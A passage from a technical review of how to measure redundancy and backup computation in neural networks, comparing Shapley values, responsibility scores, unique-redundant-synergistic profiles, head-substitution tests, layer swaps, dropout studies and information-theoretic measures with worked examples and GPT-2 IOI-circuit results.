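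No index avoids these trade-offs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the Shapley interaction index is the only index that satisfies one set of desirable properties, but that its values for single components and pairs need not add up to the total effect. For example, if three components contribute a bonus of *c* only when all three are present, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair *c*/2, so the three pairs total 1.5*c*. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair *c*/3, so they total *c*.

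### Degree of responsibility

Instead of averaging, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, look for the smallest change that would make a component decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other components whose values must change before the outcome depends on the component in question. Its degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1),

or zero if no such change exists. Their main example is an election won by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, each winning vote is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

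Each of the nine unanimous voters has a responsibility of 1/5, because four others must switch to make the result 5–4. A responsibility of 1/5 means that the network can lose any four voters, so it measures tolerance of failure. The nine values add up to 9/5, so they are not shares of a total. If changed votes become neutral instead of switching to no, eight must change first and responsibility falls to 1/9.

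This measure separates cases that get the same Shapley values. Each duplicate has a responsibility of 1/2, since the other must change first, while each member of the AND pair has a responsibility of 1. In the main-and-backup network, A has a responsibility of 1 and B has none, because holding B at zero, its output in the intact network, makes A decisive without changing any value. This is the same intervention as the freezing test. Chockler and Halpern point out that it may be unreasonable, because it means assuming that the backup would fail when needed. Ruling it out lowers the main cause's responsibility to 1/2 in their equivalent rock-throwing example. If it is allowed, A and B get the same scores as the worker and the idle component, so the measure does not detect the backup.

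Responsibility depends only on the smallest change that makes a component decisive, so it does not measure how often the component matters. Suppose the network outputs yes if A is on, or if B, C and D are all on, and all four are on. Turning off B makes A decisive, and turning off A makes B decisive, so both have a responsibility of 1/2. But A has a Shapley value of 3/4 and B has only 1/12, because A can produce the output alone while B needs both C and D.

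The definition also requires a yes-or-no outcome, so an experimenter who measures a logit difference has to choose a threshold first. There is no known efficient method for computing responsibility in large networks, because the search may have to cover a huge number of sets.

Averaging responsibility over inputs can also make redundant components look the same as components that work on different inputs. Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected responsibility under uncertainty. In their example, ten marksmen fire, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Likewise, if a different one of ten components alone produces the output on each tenth of the inputs, every component has an average responsibility of 1/10. Ten duplicates that are all active on every input have the same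 average.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the single score with three. They start with components ablated and measure the gain from restoring component i when a set C of the others is intact:

gain(i | C) = loss with only C intact − loss with C and i intact.

Three of these gains define a component's profile. The smallest gain over all sets C is its unique part, U. The gain when C is empty is its standalone gain, π. The redundant part, R = π − U, is the most that other components can reduce the gain from π. The synergistic part, S = largest gain − π, is the most that they can increase it from π. U, R and S add up to the largest gain.

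The calculation for the nine voters on a "yes" input is this report's, not the paper's. It applies these definitions with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

1. With "no" as the replacement value, restoring one voter alone gains nothing. It gains 1 when exactly four others are intact and 0 otherwise. The smallest gain is 0, the standalone gain is 0 and the largest is 1, so (U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1), pure synergy.
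2. With the mean as the replacement value, restoring one voter alone raises the total from 9 to 10 and gains 1. If any other voter is already intact, it gains 0. The smallest gain is 0, while the standalone and largest gains are both 1, so (U, R, S) = (0, 1, 0), pure redundancy.

The second result depends on the rule that a total of exactly 9 counts as no. If ties counted as yes, the network would be right with every voter replaced, and all three parts would be zero.

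| Network, x = yes | Shapley value | Responsibility | (U, R, S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | (0, 1, 0) each |
| AND pair | 1/2 each | 1 each | (0, 0, 1) each |
| Main and backup | 1/2 each | A: 1, B: 0 | (0, 1, 0) each |
| Worker and idle | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 0 | A: (1, 0, 0), B: (0, 0, 0) |
| Nine voters, replaced with "no" | 1/9 each | 1/5 each | (0, 0, 1) each |
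| Nine voters, replaced with the mean | 1/9 each | 1/9 each | (0, 1, 0) each |

Unlike the Shapley value, the three-part profile distinguishes duplicates from the AND pair. But a voter replaced with "no" has the same profile as a member of the AND pair, even though the network can lose four voters but neither member of the pair. High synergy means that a component depends on others to have an effect, but the others may still work without it. The ordinary single effect distinguishes these two cases because it is 0 for a voter and 1 for a member of the AND pair.

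In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) found a similar dependence on background in a single OR gate. Jansma measures how far an experimenter can shift the gate's average output by setting one input or both, when each input is otherwise on with probability *p*. Setting one input can shift the average by 1 − *p*, and setting both can shift it by 1. The redundant part, which the inputs share, is 1 − *p*, and the remaining *p* is synergistic. For an AND gate, the redundant part is *p* and the synergistic part is 1 − *p*. The two gates therefore have the same redundant and synergistic parts when *p* is 1/2. The method also quickly becomes unwieldy because the number of terms grows from 4 for two components to 18 for three and 166 for four.

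### Three-way XOR

The main theoretical argument for three scores concerns a network with three random binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any one input with a random bit makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other two are. The average output is therefore 1/2 unless all three inputs have their true values, in which case it is 0 or 1. The only nonzero interaction term is the three-way one, which is +1/2 or −1/2.

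Aghilar and colleagues prove that a single signed score for each pair works badly here. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair +1/4 when the answer is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0, so the same mechanism looks like cooperation on half the inputs and redundancy on the other half. They report that the Shapley–Taylor index gives every pair zero. Their own profile is (0, 0, 1/2) for each input, which correctly identifies pure synergy.

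The zero for the Shapley–Taylor index holds only if the index also scores triples, and the triple's score then contains the missing effect. If the index stops at pairs, Dhamdhere and colleagues' formula divides the three-way term among the three pairs and gives each +1/6 or −1/6. The proof is a good reason not to stop at pairs, but it doesn't show that signed scores are inadequate in general, because the full list of interaction terms determines the damage from every possible ablation, and therefore U, R and S.

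In trained networks, the three-part method estimated redundancy less accurately than the unique and synergistic parts. Aghilar and colleagues built a dataset with eight inputs whose roles they knew, including one redundant pair, and compared the estimates with the true roles. The correlation was 0.98 for the unique part and 0.85 for the synergistic part, but only 0.19 for the redundant part, where it varied widely between runs. The correlation for redundancy between pairs was 0.26.

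### All 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads

Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, so they could test every one. For each subset, they replaced the outputs of the excluded heads with their mean outputs on three-name sentences and measured the logit difference on 30 prompts. They repeated this with five sets of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. The table shows results for seven of the heads.

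| Head | Class | Standalone gain | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
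| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 help little alone but considerably in combination with certain other heads. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that testing heads one at a time would miss them. That is true of this test, but in the denoising experiments head 9.9 had the largest effect of all 144 heads. The results probably differ because denoising inserts the head's output from a clean run, in which it had already received the S-inhibition signal. In this test, the head computes its output while the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so it lacks the signal that steers it away from "John".

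Head 9.6 has by far the highest redundancy in the table, at 1.368, but this score doesn't show that other heads can substitute for it. Its standalone gain is only 0.153, so other heads could replace at most that much of its help. The rest of the score comes from a negative U, meaning that in at least one setting the head lowers the logit difference by 1.214. Because R is the standalone gain minus U, this harm raises the redundancy score. Aghilar and colleagues interpret the negative value as backup behaviour, although Wang and colleagues classified 9.6 as one of the three main name movers. U, R and S also depend on extreme values, so a single unusual subset can determine a head's profile.

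For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues take the strongest synergy and redundancy found with any subset of the other heads intact. By this measure, two of the nine voters score 1 for both synergy and redundancy when the replacement is "no". These scores describe the two voters better than an average of zero does. In GPT-2 small, induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0 had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. This fits the published circuit, where both heads signal that "John" is repeated. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, as expected when one head passes information to the other.

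The results for heads of the same class are less clear. The paper describes such pairs as mainly redundant, but its figures show more synergy than redundancy, 0.272 against 0.165 for name movers and 0.200 against 0.039 for S-inhibition heads. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy came out slightly ahead in both classes. (Their 26 heads differ from Wang and colleagues' circuit, leaving out three of the eight documented backups.)

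The larger analysis also changed the profiles of individual heads, because a head's standalone gain was now measured with 25 other heads ablated instead of nine. The standalone gain of head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and the synergy of head 9.9 rose from 0.586 to 2.560. The two negative name movers, which oppose the right answer in the intact network, had the highest redundancy scores of all 26 heads.

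## Can one component do another's work?

Removing a component tests whether the network performs worse without it, but doesn't identify which other component could take its place. A substitution test removes one component, adjusts another, and measures how much of the lost performance returns.

### Removing one head and rescaling another

In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen and colleagues call their version of this test conditional functional substitutability. For a single input, they zero attention head i and measure D(i), the KL divergence from the intact network's output. They then multiply the output of another head in the same layer, j, by a factor α. They try values of α from 0 to 3 and keep the one that brings the output closest to the original. If D(i, αj) is the divergence with i zeroed and j rescaled, the score is

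S(i → j) = 1 − [smallest D(i, αj)] / D(i).

For example, if zeroing i causes a divergence of 0.010 and doubling j reduces it to 0.004, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that scaling j undoes all the damage. The score can't fall below 0, because the values tried include α = 1, which leaves j unchanged.

The table shows the formula's results for the example networks when x is yes, using the change in the output instead of the KL divergence.

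| Network | Damage from removing one component | Score of the other component |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | 0 | Undefined |
| Main and backup | 0 | Undefined |
| AND pair | 1 | 0 |
| Worker and idle, worker removed | 1 | 0 |
| Nine voters, judged by the answer | 0 | Undefined |
| Nine voters, judged by the total | 2 | 1 |

The duplicate pair and the main-and-backup pair have no score because the formula would divide by zero, so any average leaves out the clearest cases of substitution. Every voter is a perfect substitute for every other when judged by the total, because doubling one vote makes up for losing another.

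To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Chen and colleagues score a head only if removing it causes a divergence above 0.00001. All 864 cases passed this threshold in one of their main experiments, which covered 12 images and six heads in each of 12 layers of an image classifier. Partial compensation is a bigger concern in practice. If self-repair in later layers offsets 95% of the effect of removing a head, D(i) contains only the other 5%, and the score measures how well another head can recover that 5%.

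### What rescaling can and cannot test

For small changes, the formula has a simple geometric meaning. Let d_i and d_j be the two heads' contributions to the output on this input.

1. Zeroing i changes the output by −d_i, and multiplying j by α changes it by (α − 1)·d_j.
2. KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length of the total change.
3. The best α cancels the part of the damage that lies along d_j. The part at right angles to d_j remains.

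If the best α lies between 0 and 3, the score is therefore cos²θ, where θ is the angle between d_i and d_j. The score varies across inputs because the heads' contributions and the angle between them vary.

The score also depends on which component replaces the other, partly because α is limited. Suppose i contributes (10, 0) to two outputs and j contributes (1, 1). The angle between them is 45°, so without a limit the score would be 0.5 in both directions. Replacing j requires multiplying i by only 1.1, which is within the limit, so the score is still 0.5. Replacing i would require multiplying j by 6. At the maximum of 3, the remaining change is (−8, 2). Its squared length is 68, compared with 100 when j is not rescaled, so the score is only 0.32. Nonlinear computation in later layers can also make the two scores differ. Across 5,760 pairs of heads, Chen and colleagues found a median gap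 of 0.08 between the two directions.

Because the cosine is squared, a head can also score well by opposing the one it supposedly replaces. If i adds 1 to a logit difference and j subtracts 1, removing i lowers the difference by 1, and setting α to 0 restores it. The score is 1, although j couldn't replace i. A high score is stronger evidence of substitution if the best α is above 1.

Rescaling a head's output, for example by tripling it, may also put the network in a state that never arose in training. The experimenter chooses α by comparing the result with the intact output, which the network itself cannot do. Zeroing a head removes its constant output as well as its information, so another head may get a high score by restoring only the constant part.

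Much of the measured substitutability comes from tuning α. When Chen and colleagues chose both the best substitute and the best α for each image, the average score in the image classifier was 0.37. When they still tuned α for each image but chose the substitute at random or by one of several simple rules, the average was between 0.20 and 0.26. A score of 0.2 in this experiment is therefore about what an arbitrary head would get.

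The average score weights every head equally, regardless of how much its removal matters. The best substitutes reduced the average divergence by 67%, from 0.0115 to 0.0038, so the most damaging removals must have been easier to repair than the rest.

### Similar components are not always good substitutes

Looking for substitutes by comparing components' weights or outputs would take much less computation. Chen and colleagues tested this approach by ranking five candidate substitutes for each head, once by score and once by each of six simpler properties.

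| Property | Average rank correlation with the substitution score |
|---|---|
| Taylor importance | 0.239 |
| Similarity of attention patterns | 0.018 |
| Similarity in direction of the heads' outputs | 0.009 |
| Closeness of the heads' outputs | 0.000 |
| Similarity of weights | −0.005 |
| Size of the candidate's output | −0.013 |

Taylor importance is the sensitivity score that Michel and colleagues used to rank heads for removal. It may do better than the other properties because it accounts for a head's effect on later computation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to similarity in direction, since heads with opposite outputs count as dissimilar but can have high substitution scores. But sign is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another image classifier, Chen and colleagues trained predictors on the model's internal states, including the heads' outputs. The substitutes these predictors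 chose recovered about 22% of the damage, compared with 23% for Taylor importance and 32% for the best available choice.

The best substitute for a head also changes from image to image. For a typical head, one of the five candidates was the best substitute more often than the others, but on only 31% of the 32 images. If the best candidate were random on each image, the top candidate's share would still be about 29%, so there is almost no fixed pairing between heads. Measurement noise doesn't explain this, because the best substitute stayed the same in 83% of cases after a slight change to the image's colours and in 50% after a horizontal flip.

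Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, analysed 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They grouped the neurons in each layer by how similarly they responded to images, then again by how similarly they affected the output or the loss. The two kinds of grouping agreed poorly, so in these much simpler networks also, two neurons that carry the same information may affect the output or the loss differently.

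### Does substitutability increase with scale?

Chen and colleagues summarise the scores in four ways:

- Best substitute: the highest score among all other heads in the layer, averaged over heads and inputs.
- Best of two: the same, but with only two candidates per head, so that layers with more heads have no advantage.
- Coverage: the smallest share of heads that an experimenter could keep so that every other head has a substitute among them scoring at least 0.5.
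- Effective rank: roughly, the number of independent patterns in the table of scores, divided by the number of heads. It is the exponential of the entropy of the table's normalised singular values, and equals 1 if no head can substitute for any other.

Lower coverage and lower effective rank indicate more redundancy. The table shows results for ViT (a family of image classifiers) and Qwen2.5 (a family of language models from 2024).

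| Model | Best substitute | Best of two | Coverage | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.798 | 0.900 |
| ViT Small | 0.409 | 0.285 | 0.732 | 0.860 |
| ViT Base | 0.498 | 0.289 | 0.597 | 0.728 |
| ViT Large | 0.603 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.273 | 0.162 | 0.955 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.320 | 0.195 | 0.898 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.371 | 0.218 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
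| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.443 | 0.275 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

Substitutability, measured by the best-substitute score, rises with model size in both families. But larger models have more heads per layer, and the best of many candidates tends to beat the best of a few even if the typical candidate is no better. When each head is limited to two candidates, the increase from ViT Tiny to ViT Large shrinks from 79% to 11%, and the two middle sizes score below the smallest. In BERT, the best-of-two score barely changes between the Small and Large versions (0.063 and 0.069). In Qwen2.5, however, it rises by 69%, about as much as the score without this limit.

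Coverage and effective rank can't establish whether one head can do another's work, because they also depend on the number of heads. If every pair of heads scored 0.2, the effective rank would be 0.96 in a layer with three heads and 0.84 in a layer with 16, even though the heads in the larger layer would be no easier to replace.

Chen and colleagues argue that the uncontrolled score should be the main measure because the extra candidates are a real part of a larger model. That is reasonable for measuring how easily the model could replace a given head. The best-of-two score is the relevant measure of whether scale makes heads more alike in function, and it rises steadily only in Qwen2.5. Even there, more confident predictions could explain part of the increase, because heads have fewer ways to differ in their effects on the output when most of the probability falls on a few tokens.

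### Width, depth and the number of heads

Models in the same family can differ in more than size, so Chen and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models under the same conditions. They widened or deepened a model with 12 layers, a width of 768 (the length of the residual stream vector) and 12 heads per layer.

| Model | Heads per layer | Best substitute | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12 | 0.213 | 0.124 |
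| Wider (1,152) | 18 | 0.252 | 0.133 |
| Deeper (18 layers) | 12 | 0.215 | 0.133 |

Widening raised the best-substitute score by 0.040, and deepening raised it by only 0.003. But widening also added six heads per layer, which gave each head more candidate substitutes, while deepening added none. With two candidates per head, the increases are 0.008 for widening and 0.009 for deepening, so the apparent advantage of width comes from the number of candidates. The test also covers only substitutes in the same layer, so it can't detect any that the extra layers provide. For name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, it would miss six of the eight documented backups, because those six are in layers 10 and 11.

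The same problem affects a comparison of three models with identical numbers of parameters, in which only the number of heads per layer varied.

| Heads per layer | Loss | Best substitute | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5707 | 0.201 | 0.141 |
| 12 | 3.5752 | 0.213 | 0.124 |
| 24 | 3.5780 | 0.258 | 0.137 |

The models with lower best-substitute scores have slightly lower loss, and Chen and colleagues associate better performance with more independent heads. They acknowledge that changing the number of heads could affect performance in other ways. The best-of-two score doesn't support the association, because it is highest in the model with the lowest loss. The losses differ by only 0.007, which might be due to chance differences between training runs.

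Evidence from image classifiers supports a link between width and redundancy. Casper and colleagues varied the width of several networks from a quarter to four times the standard size. In most cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of units the network could do without, the number whose activity was a linear combination of other units' activity, or both. This also happened in networks trained on random labels, so the extra redundancy isn't a sign that a network has learned a general pattern. Some of the added units can still be non-redundant. For example, if a layer grows from 100 units to 200 and its redundant units increase from 40 to 90, its non-redundant units increase from 60 to 110.

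### Substituting whole layers

Experimenters can compare components at different depths by moving whole layers. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) uses two tests. Replacement overwrites layer i's weights with a copy of layer j's, and interchange swaps the two layers. Both tests measure the KL divergence of the changed model's output from the intact model's. For replacement, Garcia tries both directions and keeps the worse result.

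Garcia then used the results to choose layers to remove from two language models. The table shows the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. It also includes results for layers chosen using CKA (centered kernel alignment), a measure of how similar two layers' outputs are.

| Method of choosing layers | Qwen3-8B, one removed | Qwen3-8B, three removed | Llama-3.1-8B, one removed | Llama-3.1-8B, three removed |
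|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| Similarity (CKA) | 9.6% | 24.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, selecting layers by either similarity or replacement gave worse results than selecting them at random, although each random figure comes from a single set of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two substitution tests performed about equally well, and neither clearly beat random selection when three layers were removed.

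A layer may be easy to replace but still necessary, so replacement can be a poor guide to the effect of removal. Suppose two identical layers each add 1 to a logit. Overwriting one with the other changes nothing, but removing one lowers the logit by 1. Interchange can also mislead, because two layers that do unrelated work can swap places without harm if neither uses the other's output. A low interchange score therefore shows only that their order doesn't matter.

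### Dropout

Morcos and colleagues inferred from ablation curves that networks trained with dropout contain duplicate copies of information, which makes them robust to the loss of random units. Two other studies measured redundancy more directly.

Lange and colleagues trained networks with dropout rates from 5% to 70%. Dropout increased the contrast between groups of neurons more than either of two penalties on large weights did, although they had expected it to make neurons less clustered. The number of groups barely changed, and they concluded that neurons within each group had become near-copies of one another. The effect was clearest when they compared neurons' responses to images, so it is stronger evidence that neurons share information than that one can do another's work.

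In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured redundancy as the information about the next layer that different neurons each provide separately. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons to copy one of two inputs or to compute XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ. Dropout increased redundancy in both tasks. After training with dropout, the copying networks could lose more than half of their neurons before performance suffered. The XOR networks remained vulnerable to losing the neurons with the most synergy, so redundancy protected them less.

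Copies also take up space that other features could use. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many distinct features a layer represents and reports that dropout reduced this number by up to half in small networks. The number fell most in narrow networks, as one would expect if copies displaced other features, but the experiment didn't count copies.

Casper and colleagues found that dropout only modestly changed how quickly removable and linearly redundant units increased in number with width. This result concerns the rate of growth, so dropout could still have changed the amount of redundancy at a given width.

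Randomly dropping larger components during training can create redundancy. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model that was deliberately given redundant mechanisms by dropping each attention layer's contribution with a probability of 0.4. A method for separating the trained network into mechanisms missed many attention subcomponents that had redundant equivalents.

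It is less clear how much dropout matters in large language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 10%, but that no dropout is reported for more recent open models such as LLaMA. They trained versions of BERT with and without dropout and tried to change facts the models had learned. One editing method, MEND, worked slightly better on models trained without dropout, while another, ReFT, worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit, but they did not test for copies directly.

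## What do information-theoretic measures count as redundancy?

Proca and colleagues measured redundancy in networks trained with dropout as the information that several neurons each provide separately. Most information-theoretic measures of this kind require only recordings of the components, not ablations, so their results can differ from ablation results in both directions. They can give the same score to components that can replace each other and to components that the network cannot work without, and they can miss a backup completely.

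### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂[1/p(x)], summed over every value x.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a component that always outputs zero has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that another removes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

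where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after learning Y. It is zero only if the two variables are independent. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, give these definitions and warn that estimates from limited data are usually badly biased if they rely on simple frequency counts. Experimenters therefore need control data to judge whether a small positive value means anything.

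Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether X affects Y, Y affects X or something else affects both.

### Tononi, Sporns and Edelman's redundancy

In 1999, Tononi and colleagues defined the redundancy of a network with elements X₁ to Xₙ and output O as

R = Σ I(Xⱼ; O) − I(X; O),

where X stands for all the elements together. If several elements carry the same information about the output, the sum counts it several times but the joint term counts it once, so R is positive.

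Suppose yes and no are equally common inputs to the nine voters. Each vote always matches the output, so each shares 1 bit with the output, and all nine votes together also share 1 bit with it. The redundancy R is 9 − 1 = +8 bits. But if a tenth component copied the input without being connected to the output, it would also share 1 bit with the output, and R would rise to +9 bits.

To measure influence instead of mere agreement, Tononi and colleagues injected random noise into the elements and measured how much information the output then shared with them. The result for the voters changes sign if an experimenter sets all nine votes independently at random:

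1. If one vote is yes, the output is yes when at least four of the other eight votes are yes, which has a probability of 163/256, or 0.637.
2. Learning one vote therefore reduces the uncertainty about the output from 1 bit to 0.945 bits. Each vote shares 0.055 bits with the output, and the nine values add up to 0.49.
3. All nine votes together determine the output, so they share 1 bit with it.
4. The redundancy is 0.49 − 1 = −0.51 bits.

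The original procedure is slightly different. *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) describes it as adding noise only to the elements whose information is being measured. If the other eight votes stay at yes, randomising one vote never changes the answer, so every single-vote term is zero and R is −1 bit.

The negative values depend on the output being a yes or a no. Suppose the output is the total of the votes plus Gaussian noise, and the experimenter injects Gaussian noise of the same variance into the votes. One vote then shares ½·log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits with the output, and all nine together share ½·log₂(1 + 9) = 1.66 bits. The nine separate values sum to 4.5 bits, so the redundancy is 4.5 − 1.66 = +2.84 bits. Readers therefore can't interpret a score for the nine voters unless they know whether and where the experimenter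 injected noise, and what counted as the output.

### Degeneracy

Tononi and colleagues measured degeneracy, in which different elements can perform the same function, with a second formula:

D = Σ [average I(Xᵏ; O) − (k/n) · I(X; O)], summed over k = 1 to n.

Here Xᵏ is a group of k elements, and the average covers all groups of that size. D is positive if small groups typically share more information with the output than their size would predict. If every element affected a separate part of the output, this information would grow in proportion to group size and D would be zero.

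They found that degeneracy was high in networks whose elements could affect the output in similar ways but also had independent effects, and low in networks whose elements acted independently or were merely redundant. *Degeneracy*, a review of the concept in biology, describes degenerate components as both functionally redundant and functionally independent. This description fits the name movers and backups of GPT-2 small better than the idea of identical spare parts.

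These measures are hard to apply to a real network. Albert and colleagues point out that R is a single number and doesn't identify which elements are redundant. Computing D requires averaging over groups of elements, and a network of only 100 elements has more than 10³⁰ such groups.

Nodes that never change state can also distort measured degeneracy. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* describes simulations of networks with ten on/off nodes. Cutting connections should have reduced degeneracy, but the measured value rose, probably because isolated nodes kept a constant value, which the measure could not distinguish from a robust output. When every node also had a 5% chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered the measured value.

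Ay and Krakauer (2007) avoid this confusion by defining robustness with two quantities: the joint causal contribution of a set of nodes, and how much the network's function changes when those nodes are excluded. An idle node can be excluded without changing the function, but it makes no causal contribution.

### Co-information

For two sources A and B and a target Y, the difference between summed and joint information is called co-information:

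co-information = I(A; Y) + I(B; Y) − I(A, B; Y).

If A and B are both copies of Y, a random bit, the co-information is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. If A and B are independent random bits and Y is their XOR, neither A nor B alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so the co-information is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, use letters to illustrate the difference between redundancy and synergy. Two copies of the same message are redundant, while an encrypted message and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it are synergistic, because neither reveals anything without the other.

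Redundancy and synergy can occur together. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that co-information equals redundancy minus synergy, so a value of zero may mean that both are absent or that they cancel.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to separate the two. Their method, partial information decomposition (PID), divides the information that A and B provide about Y into a redundant part (Red), a part unique to each source (Un) and a synergistic part (Syn):

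- I(A; Y) = Red + Un(A)
- I(B; Y) = Red + Un(B)
- I(A, B; Y) = Red + Un(A) + Un(B) + Syn

Aghilar and colleagues used the same three categories for losses under ablation, but here they describe information. There are three equations and four unknowns, so the decomposition needs another rule. A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule:

Red = the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y).

The table applies it to four systems in which A and B are random bits. They are independent except in the first row.

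| System | I(A; Y) | I(B; Y) | I(A, B; Y) | Co-information | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies: A = B = Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = A OR B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Two separate bits: Y is the pair (A, B) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unique parts are zero in every row. In the OR system, A and B have some redundancy even though they are independent, because each gives some information about the same target. Such redundancy is sometimes called mechanistic because it comes from how the sources determine the target, not from correlation between them.

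### Why nobody agrees on the rule

The last row of the table shows a long-standing problem for PID. A reveals only the first bit of Y and B reveals only the second, yet the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy. Williams and Beer's original rule, which takes the minimum separately for each value of the target and then averages, gives the same result. Harder and colleagues (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argued that Williams and Beer's rule doesn't fully capture the concept of redundancy, because it treats two sources as sharing information when they only provide the same amount.

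The minimum rule cannot avoid the problem, because it uses only the three mutual-information values. Suppose A consists of two random bits, r and a, B consists of r and b, and Y consists of r and a XOR b. The three values are again 1, 1 and 2, but this time 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit is clearly the right answer, since both sources contain r and only the two together determine a XOR b. The two systems therefore need different answers, so no rule based on those three values can be right about both.

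The rule also always assigns zero unique information to the less informative source. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the rule as standard for Gaussian variables. They say it may be inappropriate for other variables, though it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

One proposed remedy is the identity axiom, which requires the redundancy between A and B to equal I(A; B) when the target is the pair (A, B). This is zero for independent bits. But *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh et al., 2014) showed that the axiom is incompatible with Williams and Beer's axioms if no part of the decomposition may be negative. One counterexample uses two independent random bits, A and B, and a third bit, C = A XOR B, with all three together as the target.

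1. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target contains 2 bits of information.
2. Any two of the bits are independent, so by the identity axiom they share no information about the target.
3. B and C together determine everything, including whatever A reveals. So 1 bit is available either from A or from B and C together. The same is true of B with the other two, and of C.
4. Because of step 2, none of this information belongs to a simpler shared part. The decomposition must therefore list three separate parts of 1 bit each. They add up to 3 bits, more than the total of 2, so some other part has to be negative.

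*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) traces such conflicts to the assumption that information divides into parts that add up to the whole. In this example, each of the three bits can be predicted only from the other two together. Each prediction counts as 1 bit of synergy, which gives a total of 3 bits in a system whose entropy is only 2 bits.

The dispute continues even without the identity axiom. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three basic properties of mutual information cannot all carry over to PID: it is never negative, obeys a chain rule and doesn't change when the values are relabeled. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus. In *On the Structure of Information*, Gottwald and Braun (2024) reject the assumption in existing versions that a source's unique information is the same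 before and after an observer has seen the other source. In their version, unique information depends on the order in which the observer sees the sources.

Riedl and Rosas are less pessimistic because many of the rules agree in practical cases. They recommend choosing a rule that suits the data and the problem. A reported number of redundant bits therefore means little unless the researcher also names the rule used.

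### Observed information and causal role

The choice of rule makes no difference for the example networks, as long as no part can be negative. In the duplicate pair, A and B always match the output, so all of the information is redundant. In the main-and-backup pair, B is always zero in the intact network and provides no information, so none of the information is redundant.

The next table compares three measurements. The middle column gives the co-information of A and B with the output when A and B are set independently at random. The last column gives the loss of accuracy when a component's output is set to zero.

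| Network | Redundancy in the intact network | Co-information, A and B set at random | Damage from removing A; B; both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | 1 bit | −0.19 | 0; 0; 0.5 |
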